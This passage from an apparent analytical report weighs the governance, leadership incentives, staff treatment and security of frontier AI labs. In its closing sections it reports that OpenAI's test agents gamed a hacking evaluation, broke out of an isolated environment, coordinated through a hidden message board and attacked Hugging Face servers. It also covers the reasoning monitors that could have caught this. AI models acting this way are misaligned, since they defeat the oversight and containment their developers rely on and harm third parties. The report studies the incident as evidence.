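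The company needs the foundation's written consent to change its mission, create more Class N shares or sell itself. Before consenting to a change of control, or to losing its own power over appointments, the foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice. The attorney general has no veto, but would have time to go to court. A larger gap is that the foundation's board can give up the Class N shares, and with them the foundation's control of the company. Nine of that board's members also help to run the company.

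The memorandum protects the public better than the law on public benefit corporations does. California can enforce it in court, and neither side can end it alone. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. The attorneys general of both states can act if the foundation's directors neglect their duties.

California has since sued OpenAI, though under its unfair-competition and nuisance laws, which apply to businesses of every kind. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, names both the foundation and the company as defendants. The suit shows that a state is willing to take OpenAI to court, but it does not test the company's special structure.

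#### The verdicts after a year

A year after the deal, critics published the *OpenAI Report Card*. Its verdict on governance was "Met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". The critics objected mainly to the shared directors, and also to business deals with companies in which OpenAI's leaders hold stakes. They thought Christiano's appointment looked like a public relations move during an uproar over safety. A more detailed review by Not For Private Gain, written just before that appointment, rated OpenAI compliant on nonprofit control but "potentially noncompliant" on making safety decisions for the mission alone and on giving the nonprofit enough resources.

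Officials had defended the deal when they made it. In the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Kathy Jennings called it the result of "a long and intensive negotiation" that put safety and security first. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) promised that "safety will be prioritized". OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* claimed that the company had the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry.

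Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, and the officials stopped that. But compared with the 2019 structure, the nonprofit lost its right to all profits above a cap and its exclusive right to govern AGI. Two critics, Aguilar and Bracy, wrote that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the foundation received fair value. That seems too strong, because Delaware had hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the transaction. However, neither state has shown the public how it reached its conclusion, so outsiders can't check it.

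Not For Private Gain also asked OpenAI to describe, in its first annual report on the mission, how it has prepared to carry out the assist clause. The paper had found little public indication of how OpenAI now regards that promise.

### Anthropic: trustees who choose directors

Anthropic gave people outside the company power over board seats. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trustees should have no financial interest in Anthropic. They hold a special class of shares, Class T, which lets them elect some of the directors. The number they elect was designed to grow into a majority of the board.

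Anthropic's Trust has an advantage over OpenAI's arrangement in that its trustees are not the same people as the directors they choose. According to Anthropic, the Trust selects board members and advises the board and the company's leaders. Unlike OpenAI's committee, however, it has no published power to halt a release. If trustees thought a model dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors or wait until they could elect different ones.

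*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out that a sufficiently large majority of stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's lawyers described this as a failsafe, and there is a case for having one, since the trustees choose their own successors and could make bad decisions without being accountable to anyone. The majority required also rises as the Trust gains power. But the Trust matters most when investors think the trustees are costing them money, and those investors are the people most likely to use the failsafe. The essay also quotes the lawyers as saying that the trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, a list that leaves out the public, for whose benefit the Trust exists.

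Anthropic disclosed more about its structure in October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a separate Class F share. Together with the employees, the founders can overrule the Trust, which takes over only once enough of them have left. Mowshowitz thought the Trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

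On that reading, an assessor considering Anthropic would be relying mainly on its founders. Whether that is reassuring or alarming depends on the founders. Their control would give some protection against investors who want faster releases, but none against the founders changing their minds. Nobody can predict when control would pass to the trustees.

### Google DeepMind: a division of Alphabet

Google DeepMind has no separate charity or trust above it. Google bought DeepMind, then an independent laboratory in London, in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its own research group, in 2023. Google and Google DeepMind both belong to Alphabet, an ordinary company whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each.

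When Google bought DeepMind, it agreed to set up an ethics board but never made the membership public. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for more independence, including a legal structure like those nonprofits use, arguing that no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021 without giving DeepMind that independence.

Alphabet's management can replace the head of DeepMind and rewrite the safety framework. Internal councils review models before release, but they answer to the same management. Shareholders can sue Alphabet's directors to protect their own interests, but not to enforce a public mission, because the company legally has none.

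DeepMind can still be careful under Alphabet's ownership. Alphabet has a large advertising business, so it could afford to delay a model more easily than a company that sells little else, and its two founders hold a majority of votes, so they can ignore impatient investors. But both advantages depend on what a few people want. An assessor should also treat Alphabet, rather than DeepMind, as the candidate, because Alphabet would end up controlling any model weights or computing power the assessor handed over, and a promise from DeepMind's leaders would last only as long as Alphabet agreed with it.

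### November 2023: a board uses its power

When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in 2023, it had more formal power than the foundation has today. It controlled the business completely, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on it. According to Not For Private Gain's open letter, investors and employees had signed agreements accepting that the Charter came first, even at the expense of their financial stakes.

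Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

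Over the weekend, investors pressed the board to reverse its decision. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer and the board's choice for interim chief executive, sided with Altman, and the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Reuters reported that the board had also approached Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, about taking Altman's job and merging the two companies, and that Amodei declined both. Sutskever later testified that he did not know which side had made the first contact. He said that he had opposed a merger and that the idea was dropped because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised.

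On Monday, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group and made clear that their colleagues could join them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. They included Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, the board gave in and Altman returned as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him.

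Nobody had legally overruled the board. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for the new directors, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its authority, though Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety. The episode therefore provides little evidence about whether a board could stop a dangerous model, but it does show that a board needs more than the right to vote.

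OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman, but they had no way to make 700 employees work for his replacement. Many of those employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale, which the crisis put at risk. Microsoft's offer to hire them was credible because it had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it. The directors would not explain their decision, so they gave employees who might have sympathised no reason to side with them over Altman. A board that had a clear safety case and had shared it with senior researchers beforehand might have done better, but it's hard to be confident of that with so much money at stake in Altman's return.

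OpenAI's safety committee can delay a single model. This requires far less of staff than accepting a new chief executive, so the committee may find its power easier to use. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's rules let its founders and employees overrule the trustees, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to get the same result. Alphabet's researchers could also resign, but they would lose access to the company's computing power and models.

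Before any crisis, an assessor can look for signs that a safety board has power in practice. These include whether it has ever refused something management badly wanted, whether it has its own staff and lawyers, and whether employees know how to reach it. It also matters whether a large investor holds a licence that would let the work continue elsewhere. Good findings on these points are much stronger evidence than an impressive charter.

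The directors' approach to Anthropic is the closest OpenAI is known to have come to joining forces with a rival, although they did not publicly invoke the assist clause. They had the authority to negotiate, but within three days most of their staff were ready to leave for Microsoft, so Anthropic might have merged with a company that had lost its researchers. A developer that intends to keep a promise to assist a rival would have to win over its senior researchers and largest investors well before it has a candidate to help.

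## What do leaders' incentives and the treatment of dissenting staff show?

An assessor that had known in 2023 about OpenAI's planned share sale could have guessed which side most employees would take when the board dismissed Altman. Outsiders can't see motives, but filings and court records often reveal incentives, which help predict what people will do when caution costs money. Staff who disagree with their leaders are also a source of evidence, because they notice dangers long before an assessor could, and because a company's treatment of them suggests how its leaders will react to bad news about a model.

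### What the leaders own

Anthropic's leaders have disclosed the most about their wealth, because the company sold shares to the public in November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reported that the seven founders have nearly identical stakes of about 240 million shares each. At the offering price of $83, each stake was worth about $20 billion, so a safety delay that cut the share price by 5 per cent would cost each founder roughly $1 billion.

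The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. If they do, each will keep about $4 billion, and the same delay would cost each of them only $200 million. This weakens the personal motive to rush. But *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled when they will give or to whom. A founder who wants to fund a cause generously also has a reason to want a high share price. Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised 99 per cent of their Facebook shares in 2015, and few people would take that as evidence that Meta is careful with AI.

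Great wealth can also make caution easier. A billionaire who controls the votes is in a better position to delay a product than a chief executive whom investors can dismiss and whose fortune depends on next year's bonus. Anthropic's founders would keep that control even after giving most of their money away. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, found that a founder needs to retain only 2 per cent of the shares held at the listing to help decide how the group votes. The pledge therefore reduces their power very little, and an assessor may need to worry more about that power than about their wealth.

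The founders cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing, though some restrictions end after about 180 days. An assessor could look especially closely at safety decisions made shortly before those dates, when a fall in the share price would hurt the founders most.

OpenAI's two most senior leaders have different financial stakes in the company. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in it, and the 2025 restructuring gave him none. He has invested in companies that do business with it, including Reddit, which licensed its content to OpenAI in 2024. Brockman, the president, revealed in court during Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI that he has a stake worth about $30 billion, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

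For the other developers, AI is one interest among several. Alphabet does not publish the pay of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Musk controls xAI through his rocket company, SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026. Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 but holds about 13 per cent of Meta's shares and roughly 60 per cent of the votes. A delayed model would cost Musk or Zuckerberg a smaller part of his fortune than it would cost an Anthropic founder, so if either turns out to be less cautious, money is probably not the reason.

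### What the Musk trial settled

Musk helped found OpenAI and later started xAI to compete with it. He accused Altman and Brockman of betraying a charity and enriching themselves. He wanted the court to remove both men and award about $150 billion in damages, which would have gone to an OpenAI nonprofit.

The case made public many private emails, messages and notes. In one note from 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. The note is unusually direct evidence that he was thinking about money, but it does not show that money determined any decision. The case also reflected badly on Musk. According to the German broadcaster DW, Altman testified that Musk had never opposed a for-profit company and had first demanded 90 per cent of it.

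In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Goldman (2026) pointed out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure. An assessor can therefore use the sworn testimony but should not read the verdict as clearing or condemning OpenAI's leaders.

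### Bills that fall due whether or not a model ships

A company's debts can matter more than its leaders' shareholdings. Anthropic has committed $417 billion to future leases for computing and infrastructure, according to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. Mowshowitz put its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, so the leases alone equal almost thirteen years of revenue at that rate. But revenue had grown more than thirteenfold in a year, and the commitments make sense only if it keeps growing quickly. OpenAI had $1.15 trillion in long-term infrastructure commitments by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

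Both companies could afford a short delay. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had $131 billion before its listing, which raised another $81.3 billion. A developer that stops training a new model can also still earn money from its old ones. A pause of a year or two would be much harder to pay for. The assist clause applies when a project may be about two years from AGI, which is when such a pause might be needed.

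Large investors can add to the pressure. Amazon and Google both own shares in Anthropic and supply it with computing power. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, counted them among the main winners from Anthropic's listing. Google also competes with Anthropic, so it could gain from the company's success or its failure. An assessor should ask what such partners could withhold if the candidate paused its model releases.

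A public listing brings in new owners who can watch the share price fall within minutes of an announcement. Altman ruled out a listing for OpenAI in 2026, saying that he preferred to deal with safety and alignment "as a private company", according to Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*. The delay is weak evidence of how much OpenAI would give up for safety, because the company already had good commercial reasons to wait. In May, analysts thought its costs might push the date back. In June, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported that it was considering the same delay in the hope of a higher valuation. The delay would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had been ready to list.

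### Public warnings and political conduct

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI development needed to slow down. Six weeks later the company published its filing for investors. Mowshowitz thought the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He also concluded that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI.

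Lawyers write such filings cautiously, and a company can sincerely want a collective slowdown while refusing to stop alone. The race models described earlier show why that refusal might be rational. Still, investors can sue over a misleading filing but not over an essay, so an assessor should give the filing more weight where the two differ in emphasis.

Companies also reveal their preferences when governments propose rules. In 2025 all five faced the same choice over the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI:

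- OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it.
- xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.
- Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law.

The developers split differently over American state laws. California's SB 53, which passed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic was the first major developer to endorse it, while OpenAI did not endorse it and urged the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. Earlier that year, OpenAI and Google each asked the federal government to override state AI laws. When Congress considered banning such laws for ten years, Amodei publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. In 2026, OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed an Illinois bill that would have limited developers' liability for some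 catastrophic harms if they had published safety reports.

Anthropic looks best in this comparison, but David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused the company in 2025 of stirring up fear to get rules that would burden smaller competitors. SB 53 exempts smaller developers from its main duties, which makes his accusation less convincing for that law. A better reason for caution is that Anthropic already published a safety framework, so it gave up little by endorsing a law that requires one. OpenAI and Google published frameworks too and would have given up equally little, so their reluctance is perhaps more informative than Anthropic's support. They may simply have preferred one national rule to fifty state ones. An assessor could test that by checking whether they have worked to pass a federal bill with duties at least as strict.

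Musk has backed rules that would have bound his own company, but has not slowed down without them. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in the same month he incorporated xAI. The following year he supported SB 1047, a stricter Californian safety bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed and the governor vetoed.

#### The political funds

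Brockman helped finance Leading the Future, a network of political funds that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes most state regulation of AI. It campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to a fund supporting President Trump. These gifts were personal, but Brockman is OpenAI's president. In November 2026, he and Altman called for limits on superintelligence. If he has changed his mind, an assessor would expect his donations to change too.

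Meta set aside about $65 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry in 2026 state elections. That year, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that Canelakes described as advocating AI safeguards. The donation was about 0.05% of what Anthropic raised from its listing, so it was hardly a financial sacrifice. The political risk was probably greater, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department and the administration favoured light regulation.

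### Whether staff are free to speak

A lack of complaints from a company's staff is reassuring only if they were free to complain. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or disclose the promise itself. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in the company's approach to AGI, refused to sign, though he expected this to cost him about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

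Altman said that he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and had his signature on them. Within days OpenAI dropped the practice and released most former employees from their promises not to criticize the company. OpenAI deserves credit for acting quickly, but it did so only after the story was public. An assessor who found few complaints about OpenAI a year earlier would have learned almost nothing from that, because former employees had reason to keep quiet.

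Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and said that people who had signed them were free to say so and to raise safety concerns. Meta, by contrast, persuaded an arbitrator in March 2025 to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, from promoting her critical memoir, *Careless People*, because her severance agreement barred her from disparaging the company. The arbitrator did not decide whether the book was true. The book is mainly about the behaviour of Facebook's leaders and the company's dealings with China, not AI safety, but a researcher leaving Meta's AI laboratory with a similar agreement would have reason to keep quiet.

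OpenAI published its internal whistleblowing policy in October 2024, and in mid-2025 it was still the only one of the five to have published its policy in full. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a frontier developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed. Because the law requires this channel, having one no longer distinguishes a careful company. An assessor would learn more by asking how many reports staff have made and what happened next.

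The law gives no special protection to staff who go to journalists or outside safety researchers, and its main protection does not cover employees whose jobs are unrelated to these risks.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and investigated the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak said the company had told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR.

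Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their version in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that the company was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak had followed those in place at the time. Balesni had been working with other developers on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said that senior people at OpenAI knew about this and that he had removed sensitive details from what he shared. Wang had accidentally opened an executive's email, through access she had asked the company to remove, and reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking a story to the press.

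Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because a dismissal for mishandling secrets could come from a careful company enforcing its rules or a careless one using them to get rid of a critic. The written policies in force at the time and METR's account of its dealings with Korbak would help settle the question. Even if the company is right, employees who no longer know what they may tell an outside evaluator will tell it less.

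Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations and to keep its promise of employee-like access for independent evaluators. If OpenAI fired them purely for breaking rules, it would lose little by agreeing to both requests, so its response would be better evidence of why it fired them than either side's account.

### How much a resignation proves

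In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood this but believed that no rival would be as responsible, so they had to get there first. A developer that believes this will find it very hard to judge any rival fit to help.

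David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later. He had led transparency work on its safety team, and he called for AI laboratories to operate more like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He argued that periodic failures are inevitable when OpenAI releases products, finds problems and then improves its safeguards, and that these failures grow as its systems become more capable. *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that it continues to improve its safety measures.

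People who resign in protest are not a representative sample, since they are likely to be the most worried members of staff, and some go on to work for a rival or build a career on their criticism. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 300 safety staff, and that 1 in 100 resign publicly each year if it is fit to receive help and 3 in 100 if it is not. The chance of at least one such resignation in a year is 95 per cent at the fit company and almost 100 per cent at the unfit one, so a single resignation hardly distinguishes them. The number of resignations would be more useful, since one would expect about three at the fit company and nine at the other.

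An assessor can also consider what a person gave up by objecting. Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his wealth, so his objection was almost certainly sincere, although it could still be wrong. An assessor can test some claims without trusting the speaker. It can check Robinson's argument about trial and error against OpenAI's history of incidents, but it would need access to the company to check Coxon's description of staff attitudes.

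Coxon's resignation was unusual because colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported parts of it. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He thought commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors kept companies building AI anyway.

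These statements reflect well on Anthropic as an employer, provided that it has not punished the two men since, but they also suggest that it does not have the problem under control. The same worry is common elsewhere. Nolan noted that more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. Because the signatories had not resigned, it is harder to object that only the disaffected speak up, though signing alongside 1,300 others takes less courage than speaking alone.

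An assessor could reduce the problem further by interviewing current and former staff itself. It would need to choose them at random from a full list, and the candidate would need to release them from any non-disparagement agreement and promise in writing not to retaliate. A candidate with satisfied staff would lose little by agreeing. If the candidate insisted on choosing the interviewees or having a lawyer in the room, that alone would be a reason for the assessor to lower its estimate.

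## Can an outsider tell whether a developer is secure enough to be trusted with help?

Staff interviews might convince an assessor that a candidate means well, but a well-meaning candidate can still have its models stolen. If the assessor hands over its model weights and a foreign intelligence service copies them from the candidate, the assessor has in effect helped that service too. According to the American research organisation RAND (2024), at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked and could not be recovered.

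In the earlier example, the risk of catastrophe was 10 per cent without help, 5 per cent with help to a fit candidate and 20 per cent with help to an unfit one. Suppose that theft also raises the risk to 20 per cent, whether or not the candidate is fit. Helping a candidate that is certainly fit then reduces the risk only if the chance of theft is below one in three. For the candidate that reached a 73 per cent probability of being fit, help does more harm than good once the chance of theft passes about 8 per cent. Security therefore works better as a minimum requirement than as one score among several.

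Only the chance of theft added by sharing the weights counts, since thieves could also steal them from the assessor. If each company independently has a 10 per cent chance of having the weights stolen, sharing them raises the overall chance of theft from 10 to 19 per cent.

How much security the candidate needs also depends on the kind of help. Weights are hard to move unnoticed because they fill terabytes of storage. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that research know-how is harder to contain, because a short conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to pass it on. It recommends dividing such knowledge so that few people have all of it. An assessor that lends its best researchers to a candidate may therefore be taking a risk that the candidate's secure data centre does not reduce. Theft matters least for safety research,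 which the assessor might be happy for anyone to have.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels by the attacker that each should stop:

- **SL1** should stop amateurs, including hackers who attack targets at random. Ordinary commercial security products get a company most of the way.
- **SL2** should stop most professional hackers looking for an easy target. The company keeps weights only on servers, never on staff laptops, and has outsiders review its security.
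- **SL3** should stop criminal syndicates and the company's own employees. Few people can reach the weights, and those who can must use software that makes copying difficult.
- **SL4** should stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies. It involves isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave.
- **SL5** should stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to write detailed requirements for this level, describes attackers whose expertise is "years ahead of the public state of the art".

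RAND's lists of measures are estimates of the minimum needed for each level, and RAND warned against treating them as a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers can do, but much less about what states can do. States are the most important attackers here because a project that may be two years from AGI is an obvious target for them, so an assessor would ideally want SL5 before handing over weights.

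### Where developers stand

No frontier developer has published an independently confirmed RAND security level (SL) for its weights. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Lisa Thiergart said that developers' levels were "not publicly stated anywhere". She added that some still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which would put them below SL2.

Anthropic has given outsiders more information about its security than most developers have. In May 2025 it introduced stricter protections, called ASL-3, for its most capable model. They were meant to stop criminal groups and many insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company, so they would have fallen short of SL4 even if carried out perfectly.

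By April 2026 Anthropic's security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems containing model weights. RAND considers restricting access central to SL3, so Anthropic was probably still working on parts of that level.

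Anthropic's plans also suggest that SL5 is some way off. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic wrote that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, by which time powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security practices, but had put less work into the matching physical controls.

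An assessor that insisted on SL5 would therefore probably reject every candidate. It could still give help that would do little damage if stolen. The most useful might be security engineers, who could strengthen the candidate's defences before AGI, and the assessor could decide later whether to share the weights.

### Proving security without revealing it

A developer that published its defences in full would show attackers where to look for gaps. Good security should survive some disclosure, but unrepaired weaknesses and the exact layout of a network are worth hiding. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge a developer's security. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on 37 indicators, does not assess spending on the protection of weights, because companies rarely reveal it. Spending would be an imperfect measure even if it were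 known, since a company can waste money on security.

A certificate shows that an auditor found certain controls in place on a certain date. RAND's list for SL3 includes a US government standard for protecting sensitive information among dozens of other items, so a company could meet that standard and still fall well short of SL3. An assessor also has to check what the certificate covers, because one for a developer's customer products reveals little about the research systems that hold its newest weights.

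Commissioned attack tests are more demanding. A successful attack proves that there is a weakness, but how much a failed one shows depends on the attackers' skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an elite team breaks into 90 per cent of insecure developers and 30 per cent of secure ones. Secure developers are then seven times as likely as insecure ones to withstand the attack (70/10). If a weaker team breaks into only 20 and 10 per cent, the ratio is about 1.1 (90/80), so withstanding that team is almost no evidence of security. For SL3, RAND recommended an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to designs and code, and permission to act as a dishonest employee. Even that team could not reproduce everything a state can do, such as placing a spy on the staff over several years.

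A candidate could instead let vetted inspectors see everything, on condition that they publish only a conclusion, such as "meets SL3 but not SL4". Anthropic removes sensitive details from its public roadmap but shows the full version to all full-time employees, its board and the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, so it could surely show it to a few inspectors too. The assessor would have to trust the inspectors to be competent and independent, and the inspectors would become targets for anyone who wanted the candidate's secrets.

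Hardware attestation depends less on trusting people. A chip cryptographically signs a statement about the software it is running, and an outsider can check the signature without seeing the model's weights. Anthropic has built a related prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. Such methods could show that a data centre is running approved software or that nobody has swapped the model, but they cannot rule out that a copy exists elsewhere or that an engineer with legitimate access has taken a bribe.

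A clean breach record is the weakest of these substitutes, because a developer with no known breaches may have excellent defences or may be poor at detecting intrusions. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most sophisticated intrusions go undiscovered for years.

Confidential inspection probably comes closest to what an assessor needs, particularly if the inspectors choose the attack team and can read the company's internal incident records. Those records matter because a company can have warning signs and fail to act on them, as OpenAI found in 2026.

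### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began with a safety test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off some of their usual safeguards and put them in what should have been an isolated environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that some tasks turned out to be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found flaws in an internal service for installing software and used it to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another.

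METR investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents seemed to be trying more to learn how the test was scored than to steal the answers. Many already had a way to produce the right answer but believed the scoring software would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing. They still ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

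#### Warnings that OpenAI missed

The agents exploited previously unknown flaws, and even a well-run company can struggle to stop such attacks. OpenAI's handling of the warnings is harder to excuse. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were using the board, but the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 5 July, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of the software service. OpenAI repaired the service, which incidentally wiped the board, and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents had rebuilt the board by the next day.

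The main attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after a separate alert about activity in its systems, and told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI already had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI later calculated that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, though OpenAI improved the software with hindsight. Somebody would also have had to act on the alert, which had not happened in June.

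For an assessor, the most worrying part is that the agents gained administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI and reached stored passwords and keys. In RAND's terms they were insiders, whom a company at SL3 should be able to stop. Many research tasks had also been sharing a single credential, which is hard to reconcile with the principle, listed by RAND at SL1, of giving each user as little access as possible. These facts do not establish OpenAI's overall level, because a company can guard its weights much more closely than its test systems. An assessor should ask how well OpenAI had separated that cluster from the weights.

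#### What METR could confirm

OpenAI isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible and stopped training and running it. The company now requires monitoring of the reasoning of models above a certain capability whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also promised to control access to weights more tightly, and later paused training of its most capable models.

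METR did not check these repairs. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, mostly studying what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. The agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. An assessor can therefore be fairly confident about how the agents behaved, but has to rely on OpenAI's own account of the missed warnings and the improvements. Those matter more for judging its security. OpenAI's admission that it missed warnings is easier to believe than its claims of improvement, because the admission embarrasses the company.

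### Anthropic's incidents

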